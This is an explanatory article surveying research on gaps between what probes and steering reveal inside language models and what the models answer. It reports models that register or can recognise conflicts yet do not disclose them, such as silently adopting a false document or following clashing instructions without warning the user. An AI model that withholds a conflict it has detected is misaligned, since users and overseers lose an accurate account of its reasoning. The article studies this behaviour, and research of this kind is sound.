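# Access-response dissociation in language models: when internal conflict does not govern the output

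## What does it mean for a model's internal state and its answer to come apart?

Access-response dissociation is a mismatch between what researchers can find inside a language model and what the model answers. A language model continues text by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and researchers with a copy of the model can inspect those numbers while it runs. Sometimes they find signs of an error, a conflict or a correct judgement that the answer does not reflect.

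In one example from *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) showed a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen two long documents, then asked when Ireland gained independence. Document 1 gave the year as 1922 and Document 2 gave it as 1985. The model answered from Document 2 and did not mention the other date.

The model may have processed the disagreement and settled on 1985 anyway, or it may have copied the year from the second document without internally representing the two documents as incompatible. The answer would be the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the answer alone which one happened.

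### From prompt to answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in this Qwen model. Each layer computes an update for each vector and adds it to the existing vector. Part of the update brings in information from other positions in the text, and the rest is computed from that position alone. The running total at each position is the residual stream.

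After some layers, the vector at the end of the Irish prompt can hold information about both 1922 and 1985 and, if the layers have compared them, about how the two relate. "Internal conflict" means information in these vectors that supports incompatible answers or marks two inputs as incompatible, and it doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields a score for its token. Many models split numbers into single digits. Both years begin with "1" and "9", so in these models the choice between the documents depends only on the scores of "2" and "8" at the third digit.

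The difference between two such scores is the answer margin. For questions that take YES or NO, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write it as

m = u · h

where h is the final vector and u is the matrix row for YES minus the row for NO. If the model may emit only those two words, it answers YES when m is above zero and NO when m is below. A thousand numbers have shrunk to one number and then to a single bit. Each step depends only on the one before it, so the best possible guess about the truth from the answer cannot beat the best possible guess from the margin, and the margin cannot beat the vector. Some loss along this path is therefore to be expected, and it needs no special story about concealment. It becomes interesting when the lost information is the very thing that the question asked for.

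The scores become probabilities, and a decoding rule turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token each time, while sampling draws one at random, weighted by probability. The new token joins the input, and the computation runs again to produce the next. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing token by token can also produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one higher probability. In an invented example, a reply opens with "It" (probability 0.55) or "Ireland" (0.45). After "It", the year is 1985 with probability 0.6 and 1922 otherwise; after "Ireland", it is 1922 with probability 0.9 and 1985 otherwise. Across all replies, 1922 is more likely than 1985, at 62.5% against 37.5%, but greedy decoding starts with "It" and ends at 1985.

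A free-text reply can also contain neither of the answers that the margin compares. When Villuri and colleagues let an 8-billion-parameter model answer 1,200 yes-or-no questions in its own words, 113 of the replies contained neither YES nor NO. The committed response is the text the model finally produces, as distinct from the scores and vectors that precede it.

### Reading the vectors and changing them

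A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors without changing the model. To look for the kind of conflict in the Irish example, they would run the model on many prompts, half with documents that disagree and half with documents that agree, and store the vector at one chosen layer and position. They would then fit a weighted sum of the vector's entries that is high for disagreement and low for agreement, and test it on new prompts. Most probes are linear in this way. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) explains that a more flexible classifier could succeed by drawing elaborate boundaries that correspond to no single direction in the model's vectors. The choice of position also matters. Once "1985" appears in the reply, the vector there can encode the year simply because the year is now part of the input.

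Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two disagreeing pairs of documents the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two agreeing pairs 0.6 and 0.2. The probe scores the disagreeing pair higher in three of the four possible comparisons and lower in one (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to all four would leave it at 0.75, even though a cut-off at 0.5 would then label every pair a disagreement.

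*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written output caught 45.1% of the same hazards. The contrast is striking, but the paper's figure of 53 percentage points for the gap is unsound. It subtracts a hit rate at a single cut-off from an AUROC, which measures ranking across all possible cut-offs.

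A probe only observes. Steering intervenes, by adding a chosen direction to the vectors during a run. Assefa and Cho averaged the vectors from runs in which their model had answered from Document 2, subtracted the average from runs in which it had answered from Document 1, and scaled the difference to length one. Call the result v. In a new run they replaced the vector h with

h + δ · RMS(h) · v

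where RMS(h) is the typical size of the entries in h, and δ sets the strength and sign of the push. With a push towards Document 1, the model gave the Irish date from Document 1.

Activation patching uses a vector from another run, whereas steering uses a constructed one. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tried both methods on a point of grammar in *Encoded but Not Decoded*. In "John promised Mary to leave" John is the one who leaves, whereas in "John told Mary to leave" it is Mary. When asked who leaves, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters was right on 25% of the "promised" sentences, while the best probe on its vectors was right on 90%. Steering along the probe's direction changed none of the answers they tracked, at any strength. Patching did have an effect, but ten layers after the layer where the probe worked best. There, vectors from correctly answered sentences corrected wrong answers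 more often than vectors from wrongly answered ones, by 37 percentage points. The benchmark has only 48 sentences, so the figures are imprecise. Still, the output evidently did not depend on the direction the probe had found.

All of these methods need the model's weights, so most of the internal evidence comes from open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

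### Decodable, reportable, used

"The model has access to the conflict" can mean three different things, and the Irish case pulls them apart.

It can mean that an observer can use a probe to decode the conflict from the model's vectors. This depends on the observer as much as on the model, because researchers trained the probe on labelled examples and the model contains no copy of it.

A probe may detect a conflict between documents in a model's internal state even if the model can't report that conflict when asked whether the documents agree. For example, the model might reply YES to every such question while the probe distinguishes conflicting documents from agreeing ones almost without error. Gekhman and colleagues found a related but more extreme case with facts such as who wrote a book. In 9% of their questions, a probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, even though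 the true answer never appeared in 1,000 sampled replies.

It can also mean that the model uses the conflict to compute its answer, so that changing this information would change the answer. A model may be able to report that the documents disagree without using the disagreement in this way. Asking whether they agree starts a new run on a new prompt, and the model may not compare the documents when the question is only about the year. It may also compare them without any effect on its answer. For example, if a model always follows the second document, and that document gives 1985, it will answer 1985 whether the first document gives 1922 or 1985.

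In a footnote to *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) warn that an unsuccessful probe does not show that the model ignores a feature, just as a successful one does not show that the model uses it. A linear probe can miss information that the vectors hold in a non-linear form.

Lu and colleagues also write of three levels of access, but define them differently. They measure the same choice in the model's behaviour, by applying the model's own unembedding matrix to the vectors of earlier layers, and with a probe. They do not ask the model for a report. The middle measurement needs no trained classifier, but training never fits the earlier layers to the unembedding matrix, so a poor score may reflect a bad fit rather than missing information.

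### Registering, picking a side, answering, disclosing

Words like "notice" and "resolve" conflate several events. Assefa and Cho distinguish between registering a conflict, selecting a source, and deciding whether to disclose the conflict. Producing the answer is a fourth event.

A model registers the conflict if its internal state differs between a prompt whose documents clash and a matched prompt whose documents agree. Two documents make a longer prompt than one, so Assefa and Cho compared clashing pairs with the same document given twice, and with a document and its paraphrase. The model has picked a side once its internal state favours 1985 over 1922. It has answered once it outputs a year, which can be the less favoured one if sampling is random. Disclosure means telling the user that the documents differ, whatever else the reply contains.

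These events can occur in any combination. A reply can disclose the conflict by giving both dates, and then either choose 1985 or leave the question open. A reply of only "1985" discloses no conflict and doesn't show whether the model registered one. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave models two opposed roles with equal authority, and recorded whether a reply acknowledged the clash separately from which role it followed.

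When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, signs of a conflict can also appear in that reasoning. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), Gemini and two open-weight models flagged a conflict in their reasoning substantially more often than in the justification meant for the user. In the most common pattern, "silent adoption", the model follows the conflicting document and, according to the paper, never registers the conflict. Text cannot quite establish that the model never registers it, because an internal sign of the conflict may exist without any words for it in the reasoning or the answer.

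### Rival explanations for a gap

Suppose a probe on a model's internal state detects disagreement between documents with an AUROC close to 1, but the model is right half the time when asked whether the documents agree. Several explanations could account for this difference.

A model may represent a conflict internally but not use that information to produce its answer. Villuri and colleagues test for something close to this by comparing the probe with the answer margin. If the probe sorts the cases well and the margin does no better than chance, the model's vectors contain information that its output doesn't reflect.

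The margin between the two answers' scores may sort the cases well and still yield bad answers, because almost every margin lies on the same side of zero. The model then gives the same answer nearly every time. In this fault, called a threshold offset, the information has reached the scores and only their conversion into an answer has failed. Anyone with the token scores can find it without access to the model's internals.

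Changing the instruction can also create a gap between a model's internal state and its answer. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judgement, the model's internal assessment, from the verdict, the word that expresses it. The same judgement requires opposite verdicts for "Do the documents agree?" and "Do the documents disagree?", so a model that handles the reversal badly gives the wrong verdict even though its judgement hasn't changed. The reversal can also disrupt a probe that researchers fitted under the ordinary question, so the probe's score may fall even if the judgement stays the same.

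Finally, the probe may have detected something other than conflict. The Irish prompt contains two different years, but so does a pair of documents that agree on 1922 and mention in passing that Ireland joined the European Economic Community in 1973. If the agreeing pairs in the training data happened to contain one year each, a probe could score perfectly by counting years. The grammar study has a similar problem, because all eight of its German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb, and a probe can learn which verb goes with which answer. When Lu and colleagues tested their probes on verbs left out of the training data, scores on this type of sentence fell by 30 percentage points or more for six of the seven models, including the 0.6-billion-parameter model with the 90% probe. Only the probe on a 14-billion-parameter model held up. One way to guard against such mistakes is to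 compare the probe with a surface baseline, a predictor that uses only the visible text.

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same model. There may also be no gap to explain, because neither the probe nor the margin separates the cases and the model has not worked out the answer.

Even when the gap between a model's internal state and its answers is real, it is usually an average over many questions and can mislead about single ones. Liu and colleagues compared probes with "queries", the probabilities a model gives to candidate answers, in two older models (GPT2-XL and GPT-J) on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate overall, but most of the disagreements arose where the probe or the query was unsure. Only one of the three sets had many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the query confidently wrong, so an incorrect answer does not always come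 with a firm, correct one inside the model.

### What the studies call it

"Access-response dissociation" is a descriptive label, not an established term. "Dissociation" here means that an internal measure and the response vary separately under conditions that should change both if one governed the other. The studies use their own terms, which refer to different comparisons.

| Name | Study | Comparison |
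|---|---|---|
| Knowing-saying gap | Goel and colleagues | A probe's detection of a planted error, against the model's stated confidence and final answer |
| Hidden knowledge | Gekhman and colleagues | Ranking of candidate answers from internal vectors, against ranking from token probabilities |
| Query-probe disagreement | Liu and colleagues | A probe's verdict on an answer, against the probability that the model gives it |
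| Knowledge-action gap | *Interpretability without actionability* | A probe's detection of medical hazards, against their detection in written output |
| Hidden commitment | Assefa and Cho | An internal choice of source, against disclosure of the conflict |
| Disclosure gap | Lee and colleagues | Acknowledgement of a conflict on request, against acknowledgement during a task |

These definitions differ in substance. Gekhman and colleagues count knowledge as hidden only if the internal ranking is more accurate than every ranking derived from the token probabilities, so they would not count a correct judgement that is present in those probabilities but lost when a threshold is applied. The disclosure gap compares text with text, so it involves no internal measurement.

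## Do models mention conflicts that they can recognise?

Researchers can test whether a model mentions conflicts that it can recognise by comparing its replies in two separate conversations. In one, they ask it directly whether two demands or claims are compatible. In the other, they give it an ordinary task containing the same pair and check whether the reply mentions the conflict. There is a gap if the model identifies the conflict when asked but doesn't mention it during the task. The method needs only text, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are private.

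### Two opposed roles in one prompt

Lee and colleagues built their test from eight pairs of opposed roles. One prompt tells the model to be both a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible and a seller who wants the highest price, and another combines a conservative with a progressive. For each pair, they wrote 20 tasks and one direct question about whether the two roles can be satisfied together. Five small and mid-sized models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) answered each question three times under each version of the prompt, and a sixth model, DeepSeek-v3.2, judged the replies.

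The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of their answers to the direct question. In the tasks, 22% of replies stated that the roles were incompatible, 36% mentioned some tension without calling the roles incompatible, and 42% acknowledged no conflict. The gap was widest for Llama, which acknowledged the conflict in nearly all its answers to the direct question but rarely while doing a task.

Comparing 72% with 22% overstates the difference, because the judge applied a looser standard to the direct answers. Under its instructions, a direct answer counted as recognition if it called the roles incompatible or merely "in tension", whereas the 22% excludes the 36% of replies that only noted a tension. Including them gives 58%, so on roughly equal terms the gap is 14 percentage points. The acknowledgement labels also depend on the choice of judge, as the paper warns, although five candidate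 judges agreed fairly well about which of 120 trial replies declared a conflict (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

In some cases, the model may not mention the conflict because it is following instructions. The prompts told it to answer as one person, and pointing out that the instructions clash would mean stepping out of that role.

Still, users can miss a lot when a reply doesn't disclose the conflict. Of all the two-role replies, 45% followed one role and dropped the other, 30% blended the two, and 23% answered from each in turn. Of the blends, 35% leaned towards one role, and in the buyer-seller pair 62% leaned towards the buyer. Prompts that presented the roles as two simultaneous personas produced more replies that kept them apart, while prompts that merged their traits into one description produced more one-sided replies.

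*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested contradictions that a model cannot blend, as it might try to with a buyer and a seller. For example, an email cannot have both exactly five sentences and at least ten. The study also included instructions with no conflict as a control, which Lee and colleagues do not describe doing for their direct question. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected the conflicts with an F1 score of 87.3%. F1 combines the share of real conflicts that a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. A model that always answered YES would score about 67% on a set with equal numbers of conflicting and conflict-free instructions, so Claude was telling the two kinds apart.

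When Claude had to carry out the conflicting instructions, it alerted the user in 45% of cases. GPT-4o scored 84.9% on detection, yet when an instruction contained one or two conflicts, it went ahead without a warning 97.5% of the time. These results are stronger evidence of a gap between recognising conflicts and mentioning them than the persona results, because the demands directly contradict each other and the control shows that the models didn't just report a conflict whenever they were asked about one.

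### Documents that contradict what a model knows

A document can also conflict with the model's own knowledge. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* tested this with five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers first asked each model multiple-choice questions without any document, five times each, and kept only the questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then added a false document supporting a wrong option, and asked the models for a justification of two to four sentences followed by the letter of their answer.

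In one of the paper's medical examples, a stabbed patient has the signs of blood pressing on the heart and needs that blood drained. The false document recommends draining the space around the lung instead.

Every prompt in this test contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. GPT-5.4 did so most often. Gemini and the two open-weight models flagged more conflicts in their reasoning traces than in their justifications, and *Choosing a Side is not Enough* concludes that they notice the conflict and then leave it out of the justification. The length limit may also explain the difference, since a four-sentence justification has less room for a caveat than a long trace. Claude, by contrast, flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning. A trace without a flag is therefore weak evidence that the model missed the conflict, even setting aside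 the wider question of how reliable reasoning text is.

Besides silent adoption, the paper describes "flagged adoption", most visible in Gemini and Qwen, in which the model points out the conflict but still chooses the document's answer. *CausalT5k* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about cause and effect. Five models named the flaw in an argument, such as a hidden common cause, in 77% to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases the final answer did not take the flaw into account. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw 91.2% of the time but gave an answer consistent with that diagnosis only 41.7% of the time. In these cases, the reply itself shows that the model recognised the problem, so a direct question is not needed to establish this.

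Every model in the document study was more likely to keep its remembered answer when it flagged the conflict. The researchers did not control which replies contained a flag, so this result does not establish that flagging protects a model from bad documents. A far-fetched document is easier both to flag and to reject. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest flags. In a second experiment with more realistic tasks, flagging fell from nearly every reply to about a quarter as the false documents became more plausible.

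Even for a single document, the direction of influence is unclear. The model writes its justification before its answer letter, so mentioning a conflict could steer the choice, but a model that already favours its remembered answer could also write a justification to match. A better test would use the same documents throughout and, in a random half of the runs, tell the model to compare the document with what it knows before answering. If this instruction changed the answers, that would suggest that making the comparison itself affects the choice.

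### Facts known separately and missed together

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied a related failure, in which a model can state each relevant fact but picks an answer that contradicts one of them. They gave models the names of two similar scientists and a description that fits only one. One item names Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Every detail in its description fits both men except the last, which says that the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each man had received the prize.

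Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a setting that limits its reasoning, answered both fact questions correctly on 2,233 of the 2,925 items (76.34%), but still chose the wrong scientist on 424 of those 2,233 (18.99%). When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, its errors across all the items fell from 699 to 5, so it evidently had little trouble comparing the two candidates when it was given the facts.

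Yes-or-no questions are easy to get right by luck, though, and the published counts allow a rough check. Claude got exactly one of the two facts right on 667 items, and it chose the wrong scientist on 40% of them. Suppose it knew one fact on each of these items and guessed the other at random. About as many guesses would have been right as wrong, so about 667 of the 2,233 items with both facts right would include a lucky guess. At the same 40% error rate, those items would account for about 266 of the 424 errors. That leaves 158 errors on the other 1,566 items, or about 10%, so luck can explain much of the gap but probably not all of it.

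With more reasoning, Claude made 66 errors on the 2,523 items where it had both facts right. The same calculation predicts 107 errors from lucky guesses, so there may be no gap left to explain at this setting. The extra reasoning may help because the model works through the two facts before it chooses, but the study measured only answers and cannot confirm this.

### Does asking create the recognition?

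None of the comparisons between a direct question and a task can show whether the model noticed the conflict during the task. Asking whether a buyer and a seller can both be satisfied tells the model which relation to look for, so it may compare the two roles for the first time when it reads the question. During the task, it may have written in the buyer's voice without relating the buyer's role to the seller's. It would then give the same two replies as a model that registered the conflict during the task but didn't mention it.

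A positive answer to the direct question therefore doesn't show that the model registered the conflict while doing the task. Lee and colleagues are right that their results count against a pure inability to recognise the conflict, but the phrase "silent arbitration" also suggests that the model weighed the two roles without saying so.

This objection applies less to the study of scientists than to the other studies. Its main question already contains both names and the words "Nobel Prize in Physics", so the fact questions add no new clue. But they isolate one fact at a time, which may be enough to help the model.

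Asking a model about problems can also make it object when nothing is wrong. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) used questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. An instruction to check the premises led a model to challenge 57% of the sound questions. But when asked directly whether the premises were sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to those with false premises, so it rated both kinds highly. A recognition rate is therefore hard to interpret when it comes from a single wording and there are no sound cases for comparison.

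The way a prompt introduces a falsehood also affects how a model answers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model Minerva on 25 facts, keeping the fact, the question and the invitation to correct errors the same and changing only how the prompt asserted the falsehood. Minerva answered wrongly on 18 facts when the prompt took the falsehood for granted, but on only 3 when the prompt stated it as a premise. Only the taken-for-granted version led to an error for 16 facts, and only the stated version did for one. Minerva also correctly answered all 20 control questions with true premises, so it was not just rejecting whatever the prompt asserted.

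This result could mean that the model checks a claim when it is stated explicitly but not when it is assumed. The model could also detect the falsehood in both cases but act on it only when the claim is explicit. The replies alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and the result comes from one small model and 25 facts.

A model can also fail to report a conflict when asked directly but mention it during a task. In some cases in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, a model rated a false document as fully plausible when asked, yet raised a conflict when it had to use the document. The direct question cannot have created the recognition in these cases. A "no" to that question is therefore weak evidence that the model is unable to recognise the conflict.

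### Order controls and neutral questions

Researchers could test the objection by asking the compatibility question before the task in some runs, after it in the same conversation in others, and not at all in the rest. If models mention the conflict more often when the question comes first, the question has changed how they do the task. Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two roles in the prompt and found that replies which took a side favoured the first role 52.5% of the time. This rules out a strong general preference for whichever role comes first, but the swap did not test the effect of the question.

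If asking about compatibility does raise disclosure, the question may have led the model to compare the roles, or it may only have signalled that the user wants to hear about conflicts. Asking the model to summarise the two roles, without mentioning compatibility, would help separate these explanations. If the summary raised disclosure just as much, rereading the roles would be enough to explain the increase. If only the compatibility question raised it, the suggestion in its wording would be the likelier cause. The direct check also needs pairs of compatible roles. If a model called 60% of those incompatible, a 72% rate on opposed roles would be weak evidence that it recognises conflicts.

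Researchers can also look for recognition within the task itself, without asking the model directly. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model had to calculate a dollar total from a text that gave no price. When the question began with the irrelevant premise that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the total could not be determined. When it began with "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42, without mentioning that the text gave no price.

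Nothing in the first version hints that a price is missing, so the model raised the point unprompted. The paper infers that the model also notices the absence in the second version. But the second prompt differs in supplying an invented price, which the model needs for the calculation. With that price available, the model may never have looked for one in the text. It is also reasonable to read "given that" as a supposition, in which case 42 is correct. The stranger replies came from a set of reading passages, where models sometimes claimed that the passage contained the invented premise.

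Asking the question after the task has a similar limit. Before replying, the model processes the whole conversation again, including the clashing roles and its own answer, and may detect the conflict only then. To learn whether it detected the conflict earlier, researchers need a measurement from the run that produced the answer, which in practice means examining the model's internal vectors.

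## Is choosing a side separate from disclosing the conflict?

Assefa and Cho took measurements of this kind while Qwen answered questions like the one about Irish independence. They wanted to know whether picking a document and mentioning the clash depend on one internal state or two. If there are two, one could lead the model to choose 1985 while the other determines whether it tells the user about 1922.

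Assefa and Cho took their questions from FaithEval, a benchmark that supplies two documents with incompatible answers to each question. Having both answers in the prompt makes it easier to tell where a reply came from. When a system looks up a document before answering, a correct reply could reflect the document or the model's memory, as *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) points out. In the Irish item, "1985" matches only Document 2. A program could therefore label most replies, and Assefa and Cho set aside those that matched both documents or neither.

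### A direction for the chosen document

They ran Qwen on 500 questions, with the documents in both orders. They used 128 questions to build the direction v that later steered the Irish answer, 32 to pick the best layer and position, and 340 to test it. For each run, they averaged the vectors at the tokens where the model writes its answer. Written out, the scaled difference between the Document 2 average (μ₂) and the Document 1 average (μ₁) is

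v = (μ₂ − μ₁) / ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A new run's score is the dot product of its vector with v. Suppose vectors had only two entries, with μ₂ = (5, 2) and μ₁ = (2, −2). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). A new vector (4, 1) scores 3.2. The two means score 4.6 and −0.4, so the new run looks more like a Document 2 answer.

The direction worked best at layer 13 of 24, where it separated the two kinds of answer in the test questions with an AUROC of 0.994.

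### What else could the direction track?

In FaithEval's original order, Document 1 always has the original answer and Document 2 the altered one, so a direction that tracked whether the model was about to say something false would have scored just as well. Swapping the documents breaks this link between a document's position and its answer. The direction still tracked which document supplied the answer, with an AUROC of 0.993 in the original order and 0.997 in the swapped one. The swapped figure excludes the 119 of 500 runs in which Qwen made no clear choice.

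Memory is another possible confound, because a model that learned the date in training may ignore both documents. Assefa and Cho therefore asked the questions again without any documents. On 1,131 of 1,386 usable items, Qwen gave neither document's answer. They treat this as a rough check, since a model can fail to recall a fact once and still have stored it.

The last controls used 100 hand-checked questions to compare the contradictory pairs with repeated or paraphrased documents, and with one document alone. The researchers measured the signal from about 156 neurons (single units in the part of a layer that works on one position at a time), which is slightly different from the layer-13 score. These neurons are mostly in layers 11 to 14, and their activity had predicted the chosen document. What they add to the residual stream along v separated the two choices with an AUROC of 0.934, while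 random sets of neurons from the same layers averaged 0.536. The signal from the 156 neurons was stronger for contradictory documents than for any of the controls, including on questions that Qwen couldn't answer from memory.

So the signal doesn't come merely from having two long documents in the prompt, but it still concerns which document the model follows. When the two documents are identical, the model has nothing to choose between, so the signal should weaken even if no part of the model compares documents and marks them as incompatible.

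### Pushing the model towards the other document

For the steering test, Assefa and Cho picked 100 test questions with a balanced mix of choices and ran them in both orders. Without steering, Qwen answered from Document 2 in 51.5% of the 200 runs. This rate reflects how the questions were selected, not a natural preference. Steering towards Document 2 raised the rate to 74.7% of the replies that still had a clear source, and steering equally strongly towards Document 1 lowered it to 32.2%. Steering in random directions at the same strength left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

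Nearly all the replies that switched did so in the intended direction. Under the first push, 41 replies switched to Document 2 and one switched away from it. Under the second, 35 switched to Document 1 and one switched away from it. This is good evidence that the state along v influences which document the model follows. The control is only partial, however, because more than half of the 97 replies that originally followed Document 1 did not switch to Document 2.

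Gemma 3 1B, a small model from a different family, gave a weaker result. A direction at layer 12 separated its choices with an AUROC of 0.980, but steering along it changed the source in only 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction. Of the 28 changes, 27 went the intended way. The steering was also much weaker than Qwen's, at 0.05 times the typical size of a vector's entries compared with 3 times, which may explain part of the difference. Steering changed the wording of Gemma's replies more often than it changed their source.

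### A choice, or a trace of the answer?

The main weakness of the source signal is that it is strongest at the tokens of the answer itself. Probes at the end of the prompt or at the first token of the reply did much worse on Qwen. The signal may therefore partly reflect text the model has already written.

The direction works across questions with unrelated answers, so a trace of the year alone could not explain the result. The string "1985" is identifiable as a Document 2 answer only by its place in the prompt. But copying a year out of the second document could leave a trace of where the year came from, and the direction might pick up that trace after the model had already chosen.

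The steering result is evidence against the direction being a purely passive trace. Researchers added the direction over the last 32 tokens of the prompt and a few tokens around the start of the answer, before the model had written a year, so it could still change which year came out. This shows the effect of adding the direction early, but it doesn't show that the unsteered model makes its choice at those tokens.

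An additional analysis suggests that the preference starts before the neuron signal. For 30 items, Assefa and Cho applied the unembedding matrix at every layer and compared the first token of each document's answer. A preference between the two appeared at a median layer of 4.5, while the neuron signal appeared at layer 11. They conclude that the signal is a later readout of the commitment, not the place where the preference begins. Readings from such early layers are uncertain, but these agree with the other timing results.

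The model's internal state favours Document 2, and the model answers from Document 2, so its choice matches its internal state. But nothing in the text indicates that the model had two answers to choose from.

### Reading and steering disclosure

Under the ordinary prompt, about 11% of Qwen's replies mentioned the conflict. For the disclosure experiments, Assefa and Cho used a prompt that told Qwen to describe any disagreement before answering, which raised the figure to 35.3% of 1,500 replies. Another language model sorted the replies into plain one-sided answers, answers that mentioned the conflict but leaned towards one document, and answers that mentioned it and left it unresolved.

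They then built a direction for disclosure the same way they had built the one for the choice of document. It worked best at layer 17, at the last position before the reply.

| Measure | Chosen document | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: best layer and position | 13, averaged over the answer's tokens | 17, just before the reply |
| Qwen: test AUROC | 0.994 | 0.767; 0.855 for unresolved replies against plain ones |
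| Qwen: largest effect of steering | 41 of 97 Document 1 answers switched | 46 of 109 failures disclosed the conflict |
| Gemma: best layer and position | 12, last token of the answer | 17, just before the reply |
| Gemma: test AUROC | 0.980 | 0.820; 0.907 for unresolved replies against plain ones |
| Gemma: steering | 28 of 960 runs switched | No steering result |

Assefa and Cho take the different layers and positions as evidence of two separate states. They call disclosure the later state, which is true of layer depth but not of time. The model computes the best disclosure signal, at layer 17 at the end of the prompt, before it writes any reply, and computes the layer 13 signal for the choice afterwards, at the answer's tokens. This order fits poorly with the idea that the model picks a document and then decides whether to disclose the conflict, although a weaker form of the choice may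 already exist when the reply begins.

The disclosure direction may also track something other than disclosure. It separated plain answers from unresolved replies fairly well, but its AUROC was only 0.615 for separating plain answers from replies that mentioned the conflict and still leaned towards a document. If it tracked disclosure, it should have done well on both. It seems to track refusal to choose at least as much, and that refusal is closely tied to choosing a side.

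The steering results have the same ambiguity. Assefa and Cho took 109 runs in which Qwen couldn't answer from memory and gave a plain answer despite the instruction. Pushing along the layer-17 direction made it disclose the conflict in up to 29 of them. Reaching 46 required a second direction, at layer 23, that moves the model away from committing to an answer. Qwen took no side in 27 of those 46 replies. The other 19 are more informative because Qwen disclosed the conflict and still favoured a document, so adding disclosure did not require removing the choice. Since the researchers had selected runs with no disclosure, any disturbance could only raise the count.

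A more direct test would apply each intervention separately and measure its effect on both the document and the rate of disclosure. If pushing along the source direction changed the document but not the rate of disclosure, and pushing along the disclosure direction did the reverse, that would be much stronger evidence for two states than a difference in layers.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

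Neither document in FaithEval has authority over the other, but one instruction often outranks another, because developers expect a model to put their system prompt ahead of a user's request. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about form and style, such as replying in JSON (a data format for software) or in plain English. A program checked which instruction each reply followed.

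Each of the eight models followed a single instruction at least 94% of the time, so the instructions weren't hard to follow on their own. When the system prompt and the user asked for opposite things, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of trials, the lowest rate of any model. A probe on its vectors still predicted which side would win with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 (the average of its accuracy on system wins and on user wins). The probe used the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply, so this result avoids the timing problem of the Qwen source signal.

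Part of that accuracy comes from the prompts themselves. A classifier that saw only which pair of instructions the prompt contained, how each side phrased its demand, and which side made which demand reached 0.80. This baseline may be too weak because it adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it cannot properly represent a model that prefers plain English to JSON and bullets to numbers regardless of which side asks for them. Some of the 17-point improvement could reflect such preferences.

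Balp-Straffon and colleagues labelled each training example by whether the reply followed the system prompt or the user, so their probe learned to predict which one the reply would follow. When it predicts the user, the reply usually follows the user. The experiment therefore doesn't show an internal preference for the system prompt that is later overridden, although the researchers' description of a conflict signal that is readable even when it "loses at the output layer" suggests one. Every example also contained a conflict, so the probe's results don't show whether the model registers that the instructions clash.

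Steering provides separate evidence that this information affects the reply. On four of the pairs, Llama's rate of following the system rose from 0.132 to 0.530 when the researchers added the average of four probe directions, one trained on each pair, at layer 12. The direction that best separated the two outcomes at that layer predicted them well but raised the rate only to 0.156. With the averaged direction, the rate barely changed for two of the eight combinations of pair and side and passed 0.65 for the other six.

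Strong steering can also break the text. One setting appeared to reach a compliance rate of 0.276, but 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops, so the main figures count only intact replies. The checker still scored some intact replies incorrectly. In one case, the system told a steered Llama to write in the present tense and the user told it to write in the past tense, but it gave money-saving advice in the future tense. The checker counted this reply as compliant because it mostly looked for past-tense verbs and found none.

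The same experiment also compared choice with disclosure in plain text. Gemma-3-27B commented on the clash in 34.3% of its replies, yet putting an instruction in the system prompt barely changed how often the model followed it, perhaps because its prompt format merges the system text into the user's message. Gemma-4-31B commented in only 4.1% of replies and showed the strongest preference for the system's instructions. Across these models, frequent disclosure does not go with a reliable choice of side, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show how disclosure and choice are related within any one model.

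### What a detected conflict establishes

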